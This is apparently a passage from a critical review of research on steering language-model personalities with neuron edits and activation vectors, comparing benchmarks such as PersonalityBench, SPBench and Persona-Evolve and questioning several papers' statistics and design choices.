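A neuron belongs to the high pole if its δ is above 10 percentage points and to the low pole if its δ is below −10. To make the model more extraverted, NPTI raises the values of the high-pole neurons, with larger increases for larger δ, and caps the values of the low-pole neurons at zero.

Wei and colleagues object that this treats a trait as the same thing in every situation. Their method, IRIS (for Identify, Retrieve, Steer), sorts the question bank into 30 topics, such as money, dating and politics, and finds a separate set of neurons for each topic. When a new question arrives, IRIS measures how the model's neurons respond to it under high-pole and low-pole prompts, and compares the difference with the stored pattern for each topic. This gives a cosine similarity *s*ₜ for every topic *t*, which IRIS converts into a weight:

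*e*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(*s*ᵤ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 30 topics. IRIS then raises the activation of each neuron associated with the desired pole, multiplying the increase for each topic by that topic's weight. A question about a loan to a friend should therefore draw mostly on neurons found with questions about money and relationships.

IRIS probably does not select topics this sharply. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and the exponentials of numbers this close together are also close. If one topic has a similarity of 0.6 and the other 29 have 0.3, the best match gets a weight of 4.4 percent and each of the others gets 3.3 percent. Unless the code rescales the similarities first, IRIS nearly averages over all topics. It also silences opposing neurons only for topics with a weight above 10 percent, which the formula would almost never produce.

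The retrieval results are modest too. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to label each question's topic and checked how often that topic was among IRIS's two best matches. On their new benchmark, it was among them 13 to 27 percent of the time, depending on the trait, compared with 7 percent by chance. On PersonalityBench's agreeableness questions, the rate was 6 percent, which is no better than guessing, although they describe the results as high accuracy.

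### SPBench

Wei and colleagues consider PersonalityBench too easy because the baselines already score close to the maximum. They made an alternative, SPBench, which has 90 questions per trait, three for each of the 30 topics. GPT-4o wrote and revised the questions. Five psychology students rated how well the questions bring out each trait, and the average ratings ranged from 8.5 to 9.1 out of 10 across traits. The scoring is the same as before.

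| Method | PersonalityBench | SPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.27 |
| IRIS | 9.59 | 9.26 |
| P² | 9.43 | 9.10 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.09 |
| Simple prompt | 8.39 | 8.70 |
| ActAdd | 8.20 | 7.39 |

The SPBench column is the fairer comparison because its questions were new, so the baseline scores could not be carried over. IRIS leads both P² and NPTI there by about as much as before. The four leading methods each lost 0.33 or 0.34 points, so the harder benchmark lowered their scores but barely changed the gaps between them. IRIS and NPTI also used a weaker steering setting on SPBench, which may explain part of their drop. ActAdd's score fell further, and the simple prompt's score rose.

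IRIS's lead over P² comes almost entirely from extraversion and neuroticism. The simple prompt, which uses one adjective, scored higher than IRIS on agreeableness (9.66 vs. 9.09) and conscientiousness (9.02 vs. 8.66). It also beat fine-tuning on conscientiousness.

IRIS and NPTI differ both in whether they match topics to questions and in how many opposing neurons they silence, so either difference could explain IRIS's advantage. A version of IRIS that weights all topics equally would be a better control than NPTI.

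SPBench covers more situations than PersonalityBench, but it does not test whether the strength of the trait suits each situation. The judge gives the highest score to the strongest display of the trait, whatever the topic. When Wei and colleagues compared topics, questions about history and nostalgia produced the calmest answers in the neuroticism set. They suggest that factual topics naturally suppress neuroticism, which sounds plausible. But a nervous character loses marks for reminiscing calmly, although a nervous person might well do so. To get full marks, a model has to sound equally anxious on every topic, which is close to the "superficial consistency" that they set out to avoid.

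### What scores near the ceiling can distinguish

Large differences on these benchmarks are informative. ActAdd and PAS clearly trail the leading methods, and the simple prompt clearly fails to control openness on PersonalityBench. ActAdd and the method of Feng and colleagues both add a vector to the residual stream, but their scores differ by 1.40, so results from one implementation of steering shouldn't be generalized to all of them.

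With a variance of 0.74, an average over 450 questions has a rough standard error of √(0.74/450), or about 0.04. By this measure, the 0.01 difference between the vectors and fine-tuning is too small to be meaningful, while a lead of 0.17 is about three times the standard error of the difference. Luck in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain such a lead, but the judge, the generation settings or the extraction prompts still could. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote those prompts instead of Claude, Feng and colleagues' average was only 9.28, below P².

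Human rankings give similar results. Deng and colleagues had five people rank five methods' answers to 200 questions. NPTI came first with an average rank of 2.27, followed by P² at 2.32. Fine-tuning, which had the best judge score, came third at 2.37. In Wei and colleagues' ranking of four methods, IRIS came first at 2.18, but P² (2.42) beat NPTI (2.62). The judge had given P² and NPTI the same score, and human readers apparently don't agree on which is better either. Pairs of Deng and colleagues' raters agreed on the order of two answers about three quarters of the time, compared with half by chance.

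A test can avoid the ceiling by setting a target level for a trait instead of rewarding the maximum. *FATE-5* (2026) sets a target from 0 to 100 for each of the five traits at once and uses Feng and colleagues' vectors as one of its baselines. A model that makes a mildly anxious character terrified would lose points on such a test but gain them on PersonalityBench.

### Why a strong prompt is the baseline to beat

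Prompting is much simpler than steering, so a developer has little reason to steer if a written description produces the same personality. Outperforming an unsteered model or a single-adjective prompt is therefore only weak evidence that steering is worth using.

Standard steering often fails to beat prompting. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that prompting worked best on a personality questionnaire, ahead of vectors added at selected middle layers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, made the comparison stricter by adjusting steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones before comparing trait scores. These scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged here over evil, sycophancy and making things up.

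| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained steering, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The mean-difference vector, the kind Feng and colleagues use, lost by a wide margin. These traits differ from the Big Five, and models may resist some of them, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 9.60. But PersonalityBench does not hold coherence equal between methods, and a vector may have to be much weaker to keep the output as coherent as prompting does.

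Heyman and Vandeputte traced part of the problem to the constant coefficient. They found that a prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a small function to estimate the right strength at each token, so that the steered activations resembled the prompted ones. When applied at all layers, this method slightly beat prompting on the two Llama models and clearly beat it on Qwen. However, it has to be trained on successful prompted answers, which makes it less convenient than a simple vector.

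The choice of prompt also matters, and no single prompt is strong on every model. P² averaged 9.43 on Llama-3-8B, but in Deng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 8.27, below the simple prompt's 8.55. Model size seems to matter too. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen3 family, IRIS led P² by 1.70 points on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.54 on the 8-billion version and 0.63 on the 14-billion one. A very small model may follow a long description poorly, which would make any method that doesn't rely on such a description look better by comparison.

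### Which behaviours steer well

Whether steering can compete with a prompt also depends on what the model has to do. Bas and Novak compared the two on their 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts for each and GPT-4.1 as the judge. They list fine-tuning as a third method but give no results for it. These are the average trait scores out of 100 on Llama 3.1 8B for four of their five categories:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
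|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The results for the fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Double spacing responded well to steering, while writing in capitals often got worse.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes dispositions the model already has, such as how anxious an answer sounds, but cannot supply knowledge, such as what Marie Curie discovered. This explanation fits the results for public figures well. It fits those for pirates less well, because their peak scores were higher when the study varied the coefficient. The two results may reflect different choices of coefficient, but Bas and Novak do not reconcile them.

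Steered answers were also much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, which the trait scores don't measure. Across all the steered answers, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. If these averages include the very strong coefficients tested in the study, they exaggerate the damage at a sensible setting. Even so, a lead of 2.9 points on personality traits would not make up for answers that stray from the question.

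The pattern supports Persona-Evolve's use of a prompt for the persona and vectors for the manner. It also suggests comparing Marcus's two replies with a third, generated from the same prompt plus a sentence saying that he is frazzled and disorganised today.

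## Combining traits and adjusting them at each turn

The tests so far target one trait at a time, but replies in a conversation usually have to express several. Marcus has to sound overwhelmed and still be respectful. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, a public defender named Elena turns down a team lunch because of court deadlines, and her one short reply should sound both more disciplined and less sociable than usual.

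Combining traits is hard with the other methods too. Fine-tuning a model for every profile soon becomes expensive, since five traits that are each high or low give 2⁵ = 32 profiles. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), which trains models on dialogue labelled by trait, lists its focus on single traits as a limitation, because people rarely show a trait in isolation. A prompt can name all five traits, but *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found that every model tested was harder to control when the prompt set all five to extremes than when it set only one.

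Steering has a cheap answer, which is to add several vectors to the same activation:

*h*ₗ ← *h*ₗ + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …

In simple cases this worked as Feng and colleagues hoped. On their rewritten Big Five questionnaire, adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

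### When vectors overlap

The arithmetic is this clean only if the vectors point in unrelated directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) directions and −1 for opposite ones. Feng and colleagues' own figures for these four pairs, each from two different Big Five dimensions, do not fit their description of the trait vectors as "approximately orthogonal", or sometimes simply as orthogonal.

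| Pair | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | +0.751 | 41° |
| Outgoing and careless | +0.635 | 51° |
| Nervous and careless | +0.601 | 53° |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | 136° |

The claim clearly fails for some pairs of trait vectors, but other pairs are nearly at right angles, as unrelated directions normally are in a space with so many dimensions. For example, Feng and colleagues report minimal correlation between the "inventive" vector and either the "nervous" or the "careless" vector.

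Suppose a developer wants a character to be outgoing but well organised, so they add the outgoing vector and subtract the careless one. If both vectors have length 1, subtracting the careless one also removes 0.635 of the push towards outgoing, leaving 0.365. The developer could compensate with a larger coefficient, but would first have to know that the vectors overlap.

Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text that calm people are reliable and outgoing people are sloppy. The model's default style may also contribute. Its ordinary answers are already calm and dependable, so the vectors for "careless" and "nervous" may share a component that points away from composed, orderly prose. Nobody has determined how much each factor contributes to the overlaps.

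### How large the side effects are

Overlapping vectors are only a problem if they change the text in unwanted ways, and Feng and colleagues ran three tests of this. In one, they steered with the nervous vector alone and scored the answers for both nervousness and carelessness. At α = 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points (from 13.0 to 96.8) and carelessness by 15.4 (from 2.8 to 18.2), so the side effect was 18 percent of the main effect. At α = 1, it was 24 percent (7.7 points against 32.6), slightly above the 20 percent limit given in their summary.

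This is less than we would expect from the geometry. With a cosine of 0.601, two units of nervous should push the activation about 1.2 units in the careless direction, if the vectors are equally long. One unit of the careless vector raised carelessness to 83.8, but here carelessness reached only 18.2. Either the careless vector is much longer than the nervous one, or the part they share is not what makes answers careless. In both cases, the cosine is a poor predictor of how careless the answers become.

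The second test checked whether side effects add up. Inventive alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and nervous alone by 7.7, so together they should raise the score from 2.8 to 11.2. The measured score was exactly 11.2, but this is weak evidence for additivity because the inventive vector contributed so little that the result would have been nearly the same without it. Scores in a related experiment had 95 percent confidence intervals of about one point or more either way, so a contribution of 0.7 points could easily be noise. Additivity also cannot hold everywhere, because adding the careless vector to itself is the same as setting α = 2, and the second unit had far less effect than the first.

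In the third test, the researchers held outgoing at α = 1 and varied compassionate from −1 to 2, at five layers with three runs each. Extraversion never moved by more than 1.2 points, while agreeableness moved by up to 7.4. The researchers take this as proof of causal independence. It is decent evidence for outgoing and compassionate, but they don't list that pair among the strongly overlapping ones. Calm and dependable would have been a harder test. Both start near the top of the scale, so the researchers would have needed to subtract the calm vector and check whether dependability also fell.

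### Evidence that the traits interfere

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured the side effects for every pair of Big Five dimensions and found much larger ones. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each dimension, they derived one direction from text labelled high or low, steered the model both ways along it, and had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire in its own words. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the ratings under negative steering from those under positive steering, so the largest possible difference is 4.

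Steering Llama towards openness raised openness by 3.1 points but lowered neuroticism by 3.5, so the side effect was larger than the intended one. The researchers then made all five directions exactly perpendicular using symmetric orthonormalisation, which changes the set as a whole as little as possible, and repeated the test. The table shows the results for Llama, with the intended effects in bold.

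| Steered trait | Agreeable-ness | Conscien-tiousness | Extra-version | Neuroti-cism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **3.67** | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | **2.89** | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | **3.00** | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | **3.25** | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | **2.90** |

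In absolute value, the side effects average 2.2 points and the intended effects average 3.1, so removing the overlap between the vectors did not separate the traits. Apart from two entries linking conscientiousness and extraversion, the four traits that most people consider desirable rise and fall together, and neuroticism moves in the opposite direction. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis rather than one trait.

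The fractions in the scores weaken this conclusion somewhat. Every value in the openness row is a multiple of a tenth, while the rows for conscientiousness and agreeableness contain ninths and those for extraversion and neuroticism contain eighths. These denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the standard 44-item questionnaire. The judge therefore appears to have rated all five traits on the same eight to ten answers, all to questions about the steered trait. When openness was steered, for example, the neuroticism rating would then come from answers about subjects such as imagination and art. With so little evidence about the other traits, a judge might well rate a lively, curious speaker as kind and calm too, as people do. Bhandari and colleagues had no human ratings that could reveal such a halo effect.

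Even so, Feng and colleagues' results do conflict with Bhandari and colleagues'. Both groups found that a more neurotic model is also less conscientious, but the size of the effect differs. The drop in conscientiousness was 63 percent of the scale in Bhandari and colleagues' table, while carelessness rose by 16 percent of the scale between the weakest and strongest steering in Feng and colleagues' test. The groups used different models, vectors and questions, and any of these could explain the difference. Feng and colleagues also scored only a few chosen pairs, whereas Bhandari and colleagues scored all twenty combinations. Scoring every combination with Feng and colleagues' vectors would do more to resolve the conflict than calculating more cosines.

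*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* seems to give Feng and colleagues only limited support. Across three model families, its Big Five vectors reached an effective rank of 97 to 99 percent, compared with 85 percent for a set of traits chosen ad hoc. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors covers, as a share of the number of vectors, but it can stay high even when two vectors overlap substantially. By a common definition, five vectors still have an effective rank of 98 percent if one pair has a cosine of 0.6 and all other pairs are perpendicular. Removing the remaining overlap made almost no difference to what the models wrote, which agrees with Bhandari and colleagues.

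Adding vectors might also fall short if a combination of traits includes something that the separate trait vectors miss. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted a joint direction for two traits from characters who scored high or low on both, then tried to rebuild it from the two single-trait directions. With the joint direction scaled to length 1, the part they could not rebuild had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. This remainder was about twice as large with unrelated pairs of traits.

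A remainder of 0.38 means that the sum captures about 86 percent of the joint direction's squared length. Some of the rest may be sampling noise, because each direction came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the remainder affects behavior. They also used Carl Jung's eight cognitive functions, which lack the empirical support of the Big Five.

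### Sequential Adaptive Steering

Developers can also train the vectors to work together instead of correcting them afterwards. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) do this with Sequential Adaptive Steering in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. Their vectors are the weights of linear probes, and each trait has its own layer. If they trained every probe on an unsteered model, steering with the first would shift the activations away from those used to train the second. They report that chaining probes trained this way makes the model incoherent.

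To fix this, they train the probes one after another, starting with ordinary activations for the first. For the second, they steer the model with the first vector at random strengths and train on a mixture of shifted and unshifted activations. They train the third on activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and so on.

The random shifts make a probe rely less on the directions that earlier vectors disturb. Suppose high and low agreeableness differ by 1 along the direction of the extraversion vector and by 1 along a second direction, with a variance of 1 in each. Fisher's discriminant then gives the weights (1, 1), which point 45 degrees away from the extraversion vector. If the random shifts add a variance of 3 along that vector, the weights become (1/4, 1) and the angle grows to 76 degrees, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Each probe adapts only to earlier ones, so replacing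 the first trait would mean retraining the rest.

For their main test, Hoppe and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism at once. GPT-4's ratings of the questionnaire answers moved towards the target on all three traits. A model trained with direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning, barely differed from the original. Hoppe and colleagues left the simple chain of probes out of the plot because its text broke down before the traits had moved much. A second comparison, of trait scores against text quality, includes simple steering, but their conference poster describes it as a sweep of a single probe, so it provides little evidence about combinations. All answers stopped after 20 tokens, roughly fifteen words, which is too short to show whether the model can sustain a combined personality for a paragraph.

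Feng and colleagues' additions may still work even though chained probes failed. Their vectors are differences of averages, which usually steer better than probes, and are all added at one layer, so none acts on activations that another has already changed. Neither group tested the other's method, so it is not known whether sequential training would improve these vectors.

### Persona-Flow, step by step

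Even a good combination of traits suits only some moments. Feng and colleagues therefore choose a new one before every reply, with a procedure they call Persona-Flow:

1. The model reads an instruction to act as a personality analyst, along with the persona's description and the current input. The instruction also describes the model's default personality: high agreeableness and conscientiousness, moderate extraversion and openness, low neuroticism.
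2. It writes a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each of the five dimensions. Zero means that the default suits the situation.
3. The program clips any number outside this range to the nearest limit.
4. It sets small coefficients to zero, with a threshold of 0.5.
5. It multiplies the trait vectors by the remaining coefficients and adds them up.
6. It adds the sum to the activations at the chosen layer while the model writes its reply. At the next turn, the procedure starts again from the first step.

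The same model does the analysis and writes the reply. The analysis adds little time because its output is five numbers, which is much shorter than a reply. Over the 800 turns of Persona-Evolve on an A100 graphics processor, the average time per reply rose from 11.24 to 11.86 seconds, or 5.5 percent. The added 0.62 seconds would be a larger share of the response time in a chat with one-line replies.

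The instruction includes guidelines for each dimension, which recommend more conscientiousness for managing deadlines, and less conscientiousness and less neuroticism for handling crises. This may explain why the procedure made Marcus less conscientious instead of more nervous, though nervousness seems the more obvious choice for an overwhelmed man. The guidelines also base adjustments on what would serve the interaction best, not on what the character would do. Two food truck owners with opposite temperaments could therefore receive the same adjustment, unless the model takes their descriptions into account.

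### The public defender

For Elena, Feng and colleagues give the combined vector as

*v* = 1.0 · *v*(dependable) − 1.0 · *v*(outgoing) − 0.5 · *v*(compassionate)

Without steering, she thanked her colleague warmly and said she was "just swamped with case prep right now". With steering, she answered "Thanks, but I'll pass this time" and mentioned urgent files for the next day's hearings. The steered reply is firmer, but the two replies differ much less than Marcus's did. The dependable vector probably contributed little, since the test model already scored near the maximum for that trait.

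Feng and colleagues describe Persona-Flow differently in the main text and in the appendix pseudocode, so it is hard to say exactly what produced her reply.

| | Main text | Pseudocode | Effect on Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Keeps coefficients above 0.5 in size | Keeps coefficients of at least 0.5 | The −0.5 for compassionate counts only in the pseudocode |
| Negative coefficients | Subtract the high pole | Add the low pole | Less outgoing, or more solitary |
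| Vector length | As extracted | Scaled to 1 | A different strength and a different balance of traits |

The published formula for Elena subtracts the high poles, as in the main text, but keeps the −0.5, as in the pseudocode, so it matches neither version.

The choice of pole can greatly change the size of the effect. In the earlier dose-response test, subtracting one unit of dependable lowered the dependable score by 25 points, whereas adding one unit of careless raised the careless score by 81. Marcus's frazzled reply came from suppressing conscientiousness, so the intervention could have been mild or drastic, depending on the pole used. For agreeableness, subtraction had the larger effect. Subtracting compassionate lowered the compassionate score by 19 points, but adding self-interested raised the self-interested score by only 5. Under the pseudocode, Elena's half unit of self-interest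 would have had hardly any effect.

Scaling the vectors changes how large a shift a given α produces. The trait vector in the three-number example, (3, 0, −1), has a length of about 3.2. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.95, 0, −0.32), so α = 1 would add less than a third of the original shift. Feng and colleagues do not report how long their vectors are. If Persona-Flow does scale them, the dose-response scores, which came from unscaled vectors, do not show what a coefficient of 1 does in dialogue.

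Anyone with the code could answer all three questions. Feng and colleagues say in a footnote that it is public, but the footnote has no readable link and there appears to be no public repository.

### Which design choices matter

Feng and colleagues also varied the design and measured how often a model judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and all 800 Persona-Evolve scenarios. The default design predicts coefficients on a continuous scale, uses only the current turn and has a threshold of 0.5.

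| Variant | Overall win rate (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 83.4 | |
| Nine coefficient levels | 82.1 | −1.3 |
| Five coefficient levels | 80.5 | −2.9 |
| Three coefficient levels (−1, 0, 1) | 75.2 | −8.2 |
| Reads the last 3 turns | 81.9 | −1.5 |
| Reads the last 5 turns | 81.5 | −1.9 |
| Reads all turns | 80.9 | −2.5 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 82.4 | −1.0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 81.6 | −1.8 |

The results have no error bars. If the 800 comparisons were independent, a win rate near 83 percent would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference between two separate runs would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. Testing every variant on the same scenarios probably makes the comparison more precise, but the similarity between scenarios that share a persona makes it less precise. Only the 8.2-point loss is clearly larger than the noise, so the results don't reliably distinguish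 the thresholds.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the three-level result that authentic personality needs fine control over intensity. A simpler explanation is that the three-level version cannot steer at full strength, because it stops at 1 instead of 2. If the five levels are evenly spaced, they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. That is still coarse control, yet the five-level version lost only 2.9 points, so most of the damage seems to come from losing the strong settings. Testing a three-level version with −2, 0 and 2 would help separate the two explanations.

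Every variant in the table still steers the model, while the vanilla model gets neither steering nor a separate step for analyzing the situation. Describing the predicted adjustments in the vanilla model's prompt, like the extra sentence suggested for Marcus's prompt, would show how much of the gain comes from the analysis alone.

### A controller without memory

Most surprisingly, the controller did best when it ignored earlier turns. The loss from reading all turns is not much larger than the noise, but win rates fell steadily as it read more turns, and nothing suggests that the history helped. Wei and colleagues' IRIS also selects its neurons using only the current question.

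Ignoring history helps with consistency. The same persona and input should produce roughly the same coefficients on the first turn and the fiftieth, so the controller itself cannot drift. Errors don't build up either, because each adjustment starts from the same default. Persona-Flow resembles Mischel and Shoda's if-then profiles, in which a person responds to each kind of situation in a characteristic way, except that its guidelines linking situations to traits are the same for every character.

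The drawback is that the steering cannot carry a mood from one turn to the next. Suppose a health inspector has just humiliated Marcus in front of his customers, and the next person in the queue asks for a napkin. The request needs no adjustment, so the coefficients return to zero and the steering immediately stops pushing the model towards his frazzled manner. The model may still reflect his mood if the earlier dialogue is in its context, but the steering no longer helps. The threshold can make such changes abrupt, because a predicted coefficient of 0.49 has no effect and one of 0.51 applies in full.

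Feng and colleagues argue that older turns bring in outdated signals. That may be true of their benchmark, where each turn presents a new situation with its own expected emotion, so a lingering mood would seldom win a comparison. Model size may also contribute, since a larger model might be better than their 7-billion-parameter one at finding and using the relevant facts in a longer text. Instead of rereading raw dialogue, the controller could retain some memory by averaging each new set of coefficients with the previous one, so that a mood fades over several turns, but the ablations include nothing of this kind.

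Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *DeSRPA*, divide the work differently. Their system plays characters in spoken dialogue and adds two personality vectors to layer 15 of Qwen3-4B:

*h*₁₅ ← *h*₁₅ + *w*_b · *v*_base + *w*_c · *v*_ctx

The base vector represents the character's core personality, and the context vector is activated only when it is relevant to the current query. On turns that don't need the context vector, the base vector still applies the core personality, whereas Persona-Flow relies on the prompt alone when no steering is triggered. When Tang and colleagues removed both vectors and a third one for speaking style, the judge's score for personality consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.72. They did not remove the base vector on its own, so it is unclear how much constant steering helps keep a character recognisable.

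## How multi-turn test dialogues are built

Whether a controller needs a memory depends on the conversations used to test it. For Persona-Evolve, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write these in stages, each building on the one before:

1. It invents the personas and writes a system prompt for each. The instructions ask for realistic roles that involve a range of emotions, including frustration and disappointment, and list the roles already taken.
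2. It writes a storyline for each persona, with one emotion per turn. At least one emotion has to be negative. A sample sequence in the instructions runs from stressed, frustrated and complaining to relieved and optimistic.
3. It turns every step of the storyline into a scenario, a short description of a situation that should naturally bring out the emotion.
4. It describes the expected response to each scenario, including its tone, content and emotional expression.
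5. Human reviewers check the material.

This produced 100 dialogues, one per persona, with eight scenarios each, or 800 scenarios in all.

The instructions contain no request for a persona's Big Five traits. The behavioural tendencies in each profile are the closest equivalent, but the expected emotion is what changes between scenarios. The benchmark therefore does not record whether Marcus, for example, is an introvert.

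The instructions also favour scenarios that call for negative emotions, which probably gives steering an advantage because the unsteered model is so calm by default. Feng and colleagues do not report how many of the 800 scenarios call for a negative emotion, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### From Marcus's profile to the expected answer

Feng and colleagues print Marcus's short profile and one scenario from partway through his storyline, but not the rest of it. The scenario contains the food truck association's invitation and a note in Marcus's own voice about the queue and the unfinished prep, in which he is "dashing between flare-ups just to stay afloat". The expected answer is overwhelmed but respectful.

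Both of the model's replies mention these problems, so the note was evidently in its prompt. The model did not have to infer from earlier events that Marcus was overwhelmed. The examples given to GPT-4.1-mini for writing scenarios are just as explicit. In one, a friend asks about your day at work, and the text adds that you have been stressed about deadlines and want to vent. Writing in a mood the prompt describes is easier than inferring the mood from a conversation. This may also explain why Persona-Flow did best when it ignored earlier turns, since the current scenario contained most of what it needed.

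The examples end with the question "How do you respond?" The model reads a narrator's description of a scene, and nobody in the scene talks to it directly.

### Human ratings and the overlap check

Three researchers in AI and sociology rated samples of the material from 1 to 100. The table also shows automated scores, which apparently come from GPT-4.1-mini rating its own output. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance).

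| Material | Quality rated | GPT-4.1-mini | Human reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | Diversity and realism | 94.5 | 92.1 | 0.89 |
| Storylines | Realism and coherence | 93.2 | 91.5 | 0.87 |
| Scenarios | Fit with real life | 95.0 | 93.3 | 0.90 |
| Expected responses | Realism in context | – | 94.1 | 0.86 |

This is very close agreement for such a subjective judgement. Alpha compares how much raters differ on the same item with how much ratings differ overall. If the persona ratings had a standard deviation of 5 points, an alpha of 0.89 would mean that two reviewers typically differed by about 2.3 points on the same persona. Feng and colleagues report neither the spread of the ratings nor the size of the samples. They state that all 800 scenarios were manually verified, but they describe only the rating of samples in detail and do not report how many items the reviewers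 corrected or rejected.

The reviewers judged whether the expected responses were realistic, but the benchmark also depends on whether different responses would be out of character. A reviewer can agree that Marcus might well sound overwhelmed without believing that a calm reply would be out of character.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios resembled the questions used to extract and check the trait vectors. They compared all 400 questions with all 800 scenarios using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The average similarity was 0.08 and the highest was 0.21, well below the 0.5 to 0.6 that they regard as a sign of real similarity. The steered model is therefore not just repeating answers to the extraction questions, though a vector made from averages could hardly store individual questions anyway. The check does not address a more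 important limitation, which is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the scenarios and the expected responses and then judged the replies.

### How far Persona-Evolve is multi-turn

The model replies once to each scenario, and the next scenario is written before it answers, so later scenarios cannot respond to what Marcus says. For example, no later scenario would hold him to a promise to come to next week's meetup, or show the representative taking offence if he insulted them. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a persistent user would wear him down or talk him out of his role.

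It is unclear whether the model sees its own earlier answers, because Feng and colleagues do not specify what is in its context when it writes a reply. They did test how many past turns the controller should read when it chooses the steering coefficients. In the Marcus example, the steered reply mentions a broken generator and a difficult health inspector, and the unsteered reply calls the truck "Island Spice Wheels". None of these details appears in the published profile or scenario, so they may come from earlier turns. However, the model could also have made up the generator and the inspector from the background's mention of equipment failures and permits, and the full system prompt may include the truck's name. Confirming what the model sees would require the code that runs the benchmark.

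Whether the model sees its earlier answers affects how to interpret a win. If it doesn't, Persona-Evolve is a set of 800 single-reply tests grouped by character, and drift cannot build up. If it does, the steered model can imitate its own earlier frazzled replies, so part of a win in the eighth scenario could come from steering in the first seven. In both cases, the judge's instructions include only one pair of replies and the scenario's context, so the judge would probably miss a contradiction with an earlier answer.

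In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues separate a character's stable identity from its emotional state, which should depend on what has happened so far. Persona-Evolve's storylines include this kind of emotional development, but GPT-4.1-mini plans it in advance and each scenario states the current stage, so a model with no memory could still do well.

The fixed design makes models easier to compare because it gives them all the same scenarios. In live conversations, two models soon face different situations, so it is hard to tell whether one scored lower because it is weaker or because its conversation was harder.

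### Follow-up questions and live partners

Researchers can challenge a character without a live partner by preparing the challenges in advance. PERSIST, a benchmark in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), has 1,200 personas with three or four core principles each. Its dialogues last about 13 turns and test an average of 1.74 of those principles. Such dialogues can reveal that a character gives up its values when challenged, which a single reply to one scene cannot. But a prepared follow-up may not fit the answer before it. For example, a challenge written for a stubborn character makes little sense if the model has already given in.

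A live partner can adapt to what the tested model says. An insulted representative, for example, could walk away. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 personas from blog posts and set each one in a social scene with two or three supporting characters. The model being tested plays the main character, and Qwen3-32B plays the others. After each action, Qwen3-32B also decides which character is most affected and should react, then updates the characters' moods and surroundings.

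The largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, scored 1.03 points higher on adaptability than the smallest, with 1.7 billion, and 0.70 points higher on knowledge of the persona. The models seem to differ more in how well they react than in how well they know the facts, although Qwen3-32B was also one of the three judges and may have favoured its own performance.

PersonaArena is less suited to finding drift because its scenes may end before drift appears. A scene ends once the main character has clearly shown its background, personality, values, interests and experiences, or when further turns add little.

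Other researchers use a model to play an ordinary user. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, GPT-5 held 100 conversations per subject area with the model being tested, which drifted more in some areas than in others. But the simulated user can drift too. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) took 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and measured how far the simulator's activations pointed in a direction associated with the role of user. This measure fell as the conversation went on with all four kinds of simulator prompt, even though the assistant's side followed the original conversation. If a simulated customer at Marcus's truck slowly began to talk like a helpful assistant, that might cause a change in Marcus's manner.

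### Two models talking

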